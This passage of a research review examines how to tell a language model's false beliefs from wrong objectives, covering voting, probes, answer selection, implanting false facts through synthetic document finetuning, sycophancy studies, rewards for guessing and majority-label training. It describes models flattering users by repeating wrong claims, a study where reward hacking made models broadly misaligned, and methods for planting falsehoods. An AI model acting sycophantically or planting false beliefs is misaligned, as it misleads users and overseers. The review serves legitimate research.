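Villuri and colleagues raised the lead required for a yes from zero to about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. A vote discards the size of the lead because it records only which answer is ahead. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

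A unanimous wrong answer can therefore come from a general tendency to answer yes. Training to please users didn't create the tendency in this case, because the model already had it before instruction training.

Villuri and colleagues also checked whether the probe detected logical validity or only how plausible the conclusion sounded. With the premises removed, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, which means that much of the signal came from the conclusion itself. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. This is good evidence that the model had processed the premises.

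When models write their own answers, the visible text can explain a probe's success. In the same study, ten features of the text, including its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on 39 questions, each with four answers, some right and some wrong. The probe chose a right answer for 34 of the questions, against 23 expected by chance. A rule based only on features such as length and completeness did so for 35.

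### Letting a model read the solutions

Another way to test recognition is to show a model several solutions and ask for a final answer. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-1.7B eight of its own solutions to each contest problem. They told the model that any, all or none might be correct, and asked it to review and combine them. They tested the model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers matching the answer key.

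| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote over eight | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Model reads all eight, untrained | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Model reads all eight, trained | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Coverage of eight | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Without training, the model did slightly worse than the vote on average. With training, it beat the vote on all four contests but stayed below coverage.

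The mix of training examples affected accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained on every set of eight answers in which the most common answer was wrong, plus half as many sets in which it was right. When they trained only on the sets in which it was wrong, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 64.2%, barely better than with no training.

The trained model's gains over the vote were largest when no answer had many of the eight votes. When one answer dominated, the model did about as well as the vote, so there is little sign that it often overturned a strong wrong majority.

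A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the model chose a correct solution. On one geometry problem, none of the eight solutions reached the right answer, 510, but the trained model worked through the problem again and found it.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examines cases where the majority is wrong and a minority answer is right. A language model acting as judge chose the correct answer in about 7% of these cases on GSM8K and 73% on AMC. An auditing method that focuses on the evidence separating the competing solutions chose it in 65% on GSM8K and 82% on AMC. Whether a model appears to recognise the right answer can therefore depend on how the choice is presented.

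Selectors can also reject a correct majority. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), combining a judge's rankings with the vote count selected many correct answers that were in the minority. But on questions where most samples were correct, voting did better than the judge's first choice on 17.6% and worse on 8.7%. A selector that often disagrees with the majority will look good if it is tested only on questions where the correct answer is in the minority, so a fair test also needs questions where the majority is correct.

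### Regenerating the end of a chain

Bahuguna's answer-token margin couldn't separate right from wrong answers to the same question, but a signal from earlier in the chain of reasoning does better. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each chain after 75% of its tokens, let the model write a new ending, and checked whether the answer stayed the same.

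Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones for all five reasoning models on all four benchmarks. With GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad science problems, correct answers reappeared 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. On AIME 2025, the rates were 95.5% and 61.7%. Iwase and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to answers that reappeared.

To see when this could overturn a wrong majority, take a question with two possible answers. Let q be the share of correct samples, and let r and w be the rates at which correct and wrong answers reappear. If the two endings of a chain disagree, each answer gets the same weight and they cancel out. The correct answer therefore wins a large weighted vote when

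q × r > (1 − q) × w

Any q above about 25% would be enough at rates of 66.0% and 22.3%. Iwase and colleagues prove this condition and present it as a way to recover correct answers that a plain vote misses.

On a question with only two answers, however, those rates are unrealistic when q is below one half. If the new ending comes from the same distribution as the old one, changes from right to wrong must be as common as changes from wrong to right:

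q × (1 − r) = (1 − q) × (1 − w)

Rearranging this gives q × r − (1 − q) × w = 2q − 1, so the correct answer wins only if q is above one half, as in a plain vote. If q is 40% and the rates are 66.0% and 22.3%, the new endings would have to be right 73% of the time. Rewriting the last quarter of a chain is unlikely to improve accuracy that much. The two distributions can differ a little, because the position of the cut depends on the length of the original chain.

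When a question has many possible answers, the method can recover a correct answer that only a minority of samples give. Suppose 30% of samples are correct, 35% give one wrong answer, and the rest are spread across other answers. If rewriting a chain repeats the correct answer about two-thirds of the time and the leading wrong answer a little under a quarter of the time, about 20% of all chains give the correct answer twice and 8% give the leading wrong answer twice. This can happen if chains that reach the leading wrong answer often end in a third answer when the model rewrites them.

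The main benefit of the weighted vote was that it used fewer tokens. It matched the accuracy of a very large plain vote with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, while its final accuracy was usually higher by a few points at most.

Regeneration tests how stable an answer is once most of the reasoning is written, so it still measures what the model outputs. A wrong answer that keeps reappearing could reflect a false belief, but it could also follow from an arithmetic slip in the reasoning that was kept.

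### What the model's own choice would show

The cleanest test for the hill ride problem uses the same model with no further training. An experimenter shows the model the answers 15 and 20, asks which is correct, and repeats the question many times with the answers in both orders.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Chooses 15 almost every time | The model can recognise the answer but usually fails to produce it, or the vote misses it |
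| Chooses 20 almost every time | A belief error, or a reasoning habit that also affects its checking |
| Chooses whichever comes first | A preference for a position |
| Chooses each about half the time | No settled view |

If the model reliably chooses 15, the fact that 20 was its most common answer is poor evidence that it believes 20 is correct. If it chooses 20, a mistaken belief is more likely, but the model may just be averaging the two speeds again. The evidence for a mistaken belief is stronger if the model still chooses 20 after reading a correct solution that divides 60 miles by four hours, and if it makes the same mistake when planning a journey.

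When the model is shown full solutions, a correct choice is weaker evidence that it already held the answer. A model that chooses 15 after reading that solution has shown that it can follow the argument, but it may never have produced the argument itself. For a fact such as the maker of a bus, the name comes with no argument to follow, so choosing it is better evidence that the model had stored the fact.

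Training a selector with correct labels makes the result harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues' trained model shows that eight solutions often contain enough information for a selector trained this way to beat the vote. When they trained the model to solve the same problems directly, its accuracy changed much less, so the extra problems alone don't explain the gain. But the selector training may have taught the model to check solutions in a way it couldn't before. The untrained model is a fairer test of what it could already recognise, and it did no better than the vote.

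Probes also learn from correct labels, though a linear probe has much less room to learn a new skill than a whole model does, and Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with the test. The most useful comparison for a trained selector would be its accuracy, before and after training, on questions where the correct answer is in the minority. If it can choose an answer only after training, that is weak evidence that the original model held the answer.

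## Errors with a known cause: false beliefs and wrong objectives

When a model keeps choosing 20 for the hill ride, an observer has to infer the cause from its answers. Researchers can also introduce the cause themselves, by planting a falsehood in a model or adding a user's mistaken opinion to the prompt, and then see which tests reveal it.

### Misconceptions copied from people

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was an early test for errors that models pick up from human writing. It has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best of the models tested, all now obsolete, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. One would expect this if the false answers come from the training text, because a model that imitates people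 better also imitates their mistakes better.

A model that repeats a common misconception may have a false belief or a wrong objective. If it has learned only to predict human text, repeating the misconception helps it do that, whether or not it represents the claim as false. Chen and colleagues applied majority voting to answers on TruthfulQA, but a voting curve can't show which kind of error caused a wrong answer, and nobody controlled the models' training data.

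### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) chose the falsehoods themselves. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, adapts an earlier pipeline and has four steps.

1. They write several paragraphs describing a world in which the falsehood is true, with supporting reasons and consequences.
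2. A language model proposes types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for each type. It writes the documents in full, criticises them and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. They put the same marker at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without this step, the model brings up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.
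4. They train a finished chat model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text of this mixture.

They implanted 24 falsehoods, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a made-up recent event, while others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, they tried a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) and editing the model's weights directly.

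The first set of tests checked whether the model used the false fact in other tasks. For the one about cake, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents usually relied on the false fact, as did models given the persuasive prompt, but directly edited models mostly did not.

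In the second set, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage stating the falsehood, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false facts, while the models trained on documents mostly kept them, except for some of the least plausible ones. A model trained on the gravity falsehood used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. If a belief must hold across contexts, the model only partially believed the law.

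The third set used probes. For most facts, an ordinary truth probe classified the false statement as true and the real fact as false, both in the models trained on documents and in the prompted models. The prompted models had abandoned the same false statements under pressure, so this probe result alone is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

A stricter probe learned to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true facts implanted in the same way, and then classified a fact it hadn't seen. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that the model may believe even the falsehoods the probe catches, because the probe could be detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their unusually frequent use of words expressing surprise.

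### Believing and pretending

In one control, Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend the false fact was true. It scored well on direct questions, much like a model with an implanted belief, but it scored poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Asking the direct question a thousand times would therefore be a poor way to tell pretence from belief.

They also varied the training text. In one version, every document began with a warning that its contents were false and had been inserted to mislead language models. The warning made little difference except for the most implausible claims. In another version, they trained the model on conversations in which its instructions said the claims were false but told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers, even though the conversations had also repeated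 the false claims.

Slocum and colleagues varied how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about six falsehoods implanted in it, up to about 1,200 tokens, and the share of false answers hardly changed. The model reversed its position partway through a chain of reasoning in at most 10% of cases. If most chains end with the position they started with, a vote over many chains should mainly reproduce the model's initial leaning. Slocum and colleagues didn't test this, because they varied the length of the reasoning and not the number of samples.

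An implanted belief can also change what a model says without affecting how it learns. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but they became broadly misaligned when further training taught them to do it. The documents didn't prevent this side effect, whereas telling a model during the later training that reward hacking is acceptable does. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on such documents can add new associations predictably but does not easily override existing ones. Their documents concerned what is acceptable, not plain facts, so the result may not apply to factual beliefs, such as those about cake temperatures.

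### When the user's opinion moves the answer

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, is convenient to study because an experimenter can switch it on and off by changing one sentence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chat assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

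One of their experiments closely resembles deleting the user's remark from the hill ride question. They chose 15 famous poems and checked that every assistant could name the author of each. Then a user asked the assistants to analyze a poem and credited it to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the error, because they could name the right poet.

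To find out whether training rewards sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses in which people had picked the one they preferred. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of their choice, although truthfulness also helped. Developers use such choices to train a preference model, which scores an assistant's responses during later training. The preference model for Claude 2 favoured a sycophantic response over a short, truthful correction 95% of the time.

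That comparison favoured the sycophantic response, which was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually scored it higher. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

A related experiment shows how a wrong objective can affect the choice between samples. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 responses per misconception from a model they had told to be sycophantic. For about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, at least one response was truthful. The preference model picked a truthful response for only about 25%, so for roughly half of these misconceptions it picked an untruthful response when a truthful one was available.

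### How hard the remark pushes, and how firm the answer was

A user's remark changes the winning answer only if its influence is greater than the model's initial lead for its own answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure the two separately. They show a multiple-choice question with and without a suggestion, read the probabilities of the option letters, and calculate

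gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a user's remark gives a push of 3.8 towards 20 on the hill ride, 15 and 20 are the only options, and the sampled votes follow these probabilities.

| Chance of 15 without the remark | Chance of 15 with the remark | Result of a very large vote with the remark |
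|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 20 |
| 95% | 30% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 15 |

The remark has the same influence in every row, but in the last row the vote hides it. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they compared 13 versions of open models from five families, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training made the models' leads two to twenty times as large. The assistants therefore changed their answers less often than the original models, even though the suggestion influenced them no less.

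Deferring to a user may not always reflect a wrong objective. Every original model deferred to claims in the prompt before any training on human approval, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. This looks more like treating a claim as evidence, which can be reasonable, than like trying to please someone.

Just stating that B was one of the listed options raised the probability of B. This accounted for between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so part of that effect wasn't deference. Deleting "I make it 20" from the hill ride prompt removes both the opinion and the mention of 20. A fairer comparison would replace the remark with a sentence that mentions 20 without endorsing it.

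Objections in conversation had a different effect. After a model answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied that they didn't think the answer was right. Most of the original models largely kept their answers, but every assistant gave up correct answers more often than the model it came from. When the user also named an alternative, assistants switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

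In most of the model families, the assistants changed high-confidence answers almost as readily as low-confidence ones. A model that was weighing evidence should change its high-confidence answers less readily, so Yao and colleagues call this behavior compliance. This pattern is better evidence of a wrong objective than a changed answer alone. The tests covered mostly small models that answered with a single letter, and models that reason before answering may behave differently.

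Similar answers may have different causes. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while the models' internal activity separated the kinds perfectly. Some of that separation may come from differences between the situations, since each kind responds most strongly to different inputs. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and noted that researchers have trouble distinguishing it from related behaviour.

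### Rewards for guessing

A model can also give a wrong answer because its training favours any answer over none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks that score answers this way.

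Scoring that gives a model no reason to admit ignorance can make a wrong answer the most common one, even if the model doesn't believe it. Asked for the birthday of an obscure person, a model might spread its answers over hundreds of dates, with 3% on the most common one. A large enough vote will return that date. If the scoring had made it worthwhile to admit ignorance, "I don't know" might have been the most common answer.

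One way to test whether a model is guessing or holds a false belief is to change the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). A tester could tell the model that wrong answers lose nine points, so it should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. A model that was guessing should then abstain, while one that firmly believes the answer to the hill ride problem is 20 should still give that answer. The test is informative mainly when the model abstains. If it keeps answering, it may hold a belief, or it may have learned to guess so thoroughly that it ignores the instruction.

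### Majority answers as training labels

Some training methods reward a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known one, test-time reinforcement learning, for problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Responses that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats.

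This training often works well. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. On several benchmarks, the trained model scored higher with one sample than the original model did with a majority vote over 64.

At the start of one AIME run, the voted label was correct on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Even on the problems with a wrong label, about 87% of the rewards must have been correct. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". When the label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. Only responses that match the false label or give the correct answer get the wrong reward, and the errors on these problems were so scattered that both groups were small.

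This kind of luck depends on errors being scattered. In the hill ride as first described, 50% of samples give the mode, 20, which is wrong, and 40% give the correct answer, 15. The program would reward the first group and penalise the second, so 90% of the rewards would be wrong. If 15 and 20 were the only options, every reward would be wrong. The method's results fit this account. Across six models, it raised accuracy by 5 to 27 points on AIME, where answers are numbers, but changed it by −1.4 to +4.9 points on GPQA, which is multiple choice. The question format may not be the whole explanation, because the models may also have lacked the scientific knowledge to improve.

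When the majority answer used as the training label is wrong, training can reinforce the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding the false answer makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin and the model earns even more reward for giving it. The share of questions with a false majority rose sharply with difficulty. In *Hi-TTRL* (2026), a small Qwen model trained this way on the Minerva benchmark ended up agreeing with its own majority almost every time. Its true accuracy fell to nearly zero, though the training would have looked successful to anyone measuring only agreement.

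*TRUER* (2026) examined which rewards were wrong when a similar model trained on MATH-500. Near the end of training, 82% of the wrong rewards went to incorrect answers that matched the label, and in the other 18% a correct answer earned nothing. So on questions with a false label, the winning wrong answer outnumbered the correct one by more than four to one.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through training. Averaged over three models and two benchmarks, performance fell on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The decline doesn't show in average accuracy because the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve. The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems,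 compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

The paper describes the problems that got worse as "corrupted from correct to incorrect", which is too strong for the Llama result. If the model had ended up wrong every time on these problems, which were 53.8% of the total, its accuracy couldn't have exceeded 46.2%. It was 52.1%, up from 43.9% before training, so the model must still have answered many of them correctly some of the time.

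A majority-vote label can be false because the model's most probable answer (its mode) is wrong, or because the answers sampled for one vote happened to favor a wrong one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these two causes and point out that one generally can't identify a wrong mode without outside information, because a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a decisive right one.

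When training rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, a wrong answer that happens to win a near-tie can become a nearly unanimous error. High agreement after such training is little evidence that the model ever had a firm view. The error comes from a wrong objective, because the reward favoured agreement over correctness, but the model might now hold a false belief as well. A model that has learned to answer 20 every time might also have started to use that figure when planning journeys.

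### Two causes, one voting curve

Suppose a tester offers two models the options 15 and 20 for the hill ride. The first was trained on thousands of synthetic documents stating that the average speed over two equal distances is halfway between the two speeds, and it believes this. The second does not have this false belief but tends to agree with users. The prompt ends with "I make it 20", and each model answers 20 in 70% of samples and 15 in 30%.

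The tester then deletes the remark. To keep the example simple, assume the remark had no effect on the first model. The second model now answers 15 in 95% of samples, as in the middle row of the earlier table. These are the chances that a vote returns 15.

| Samples (K) | Either model, with the remark | False belief, remark deleted | Sycophancy, remark deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 95.0% |
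| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 12.6% | almost 100% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 2.6% | almost 100% |

With the remark in place, the two models have the same voting curve and expected agreement, and their votes take the same number of samples to settle. For independent samples, all three depend only on the answer distribution, so no calculation based on the final answers can distinguish the models, however many samples the tester draws. The written reasoning might give a clue, such as a mention of the user's figure, but a remark can influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

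This conclusion rests on arithmetic, because no published study appears to have plotted voting curves for implanted facts or for sycophantic errors. To test it, researchers could repeatedly sample a model with an implanted fact and a model misled by a user's remark, then find two questions on which the answer distributions match. The voting curves should then match too. Researchers could learn more by measuring how often each curve changes when they delete the remark, since real models probably mix the two causes.

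A remark will probably also sway a model that holds the false belief, so the tester should check which answer wins without the remark, not just whether the percentages move. The tester can also reverse the remark. If the user writes "I make it 15" and the answer changes to 15, the model is responding to the user. The neutral sentence about 20 is a control that shows how much of the change comes from seeing the number.

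If 20 still wins after the tester deletes the remark, the remark isn't the main cause, but the model doesn't necessarily believe the answer is 20. It may have learned to guess or to agree with its own majority, and deleting text from the prompt can't test for either. The tester can instead change the penalty for a wrong answer, or put the same question to a copy of the model saved before the suspect training. A belief is more likely to be the cause if the model still defends 20 when told to work out the answer from first principles.
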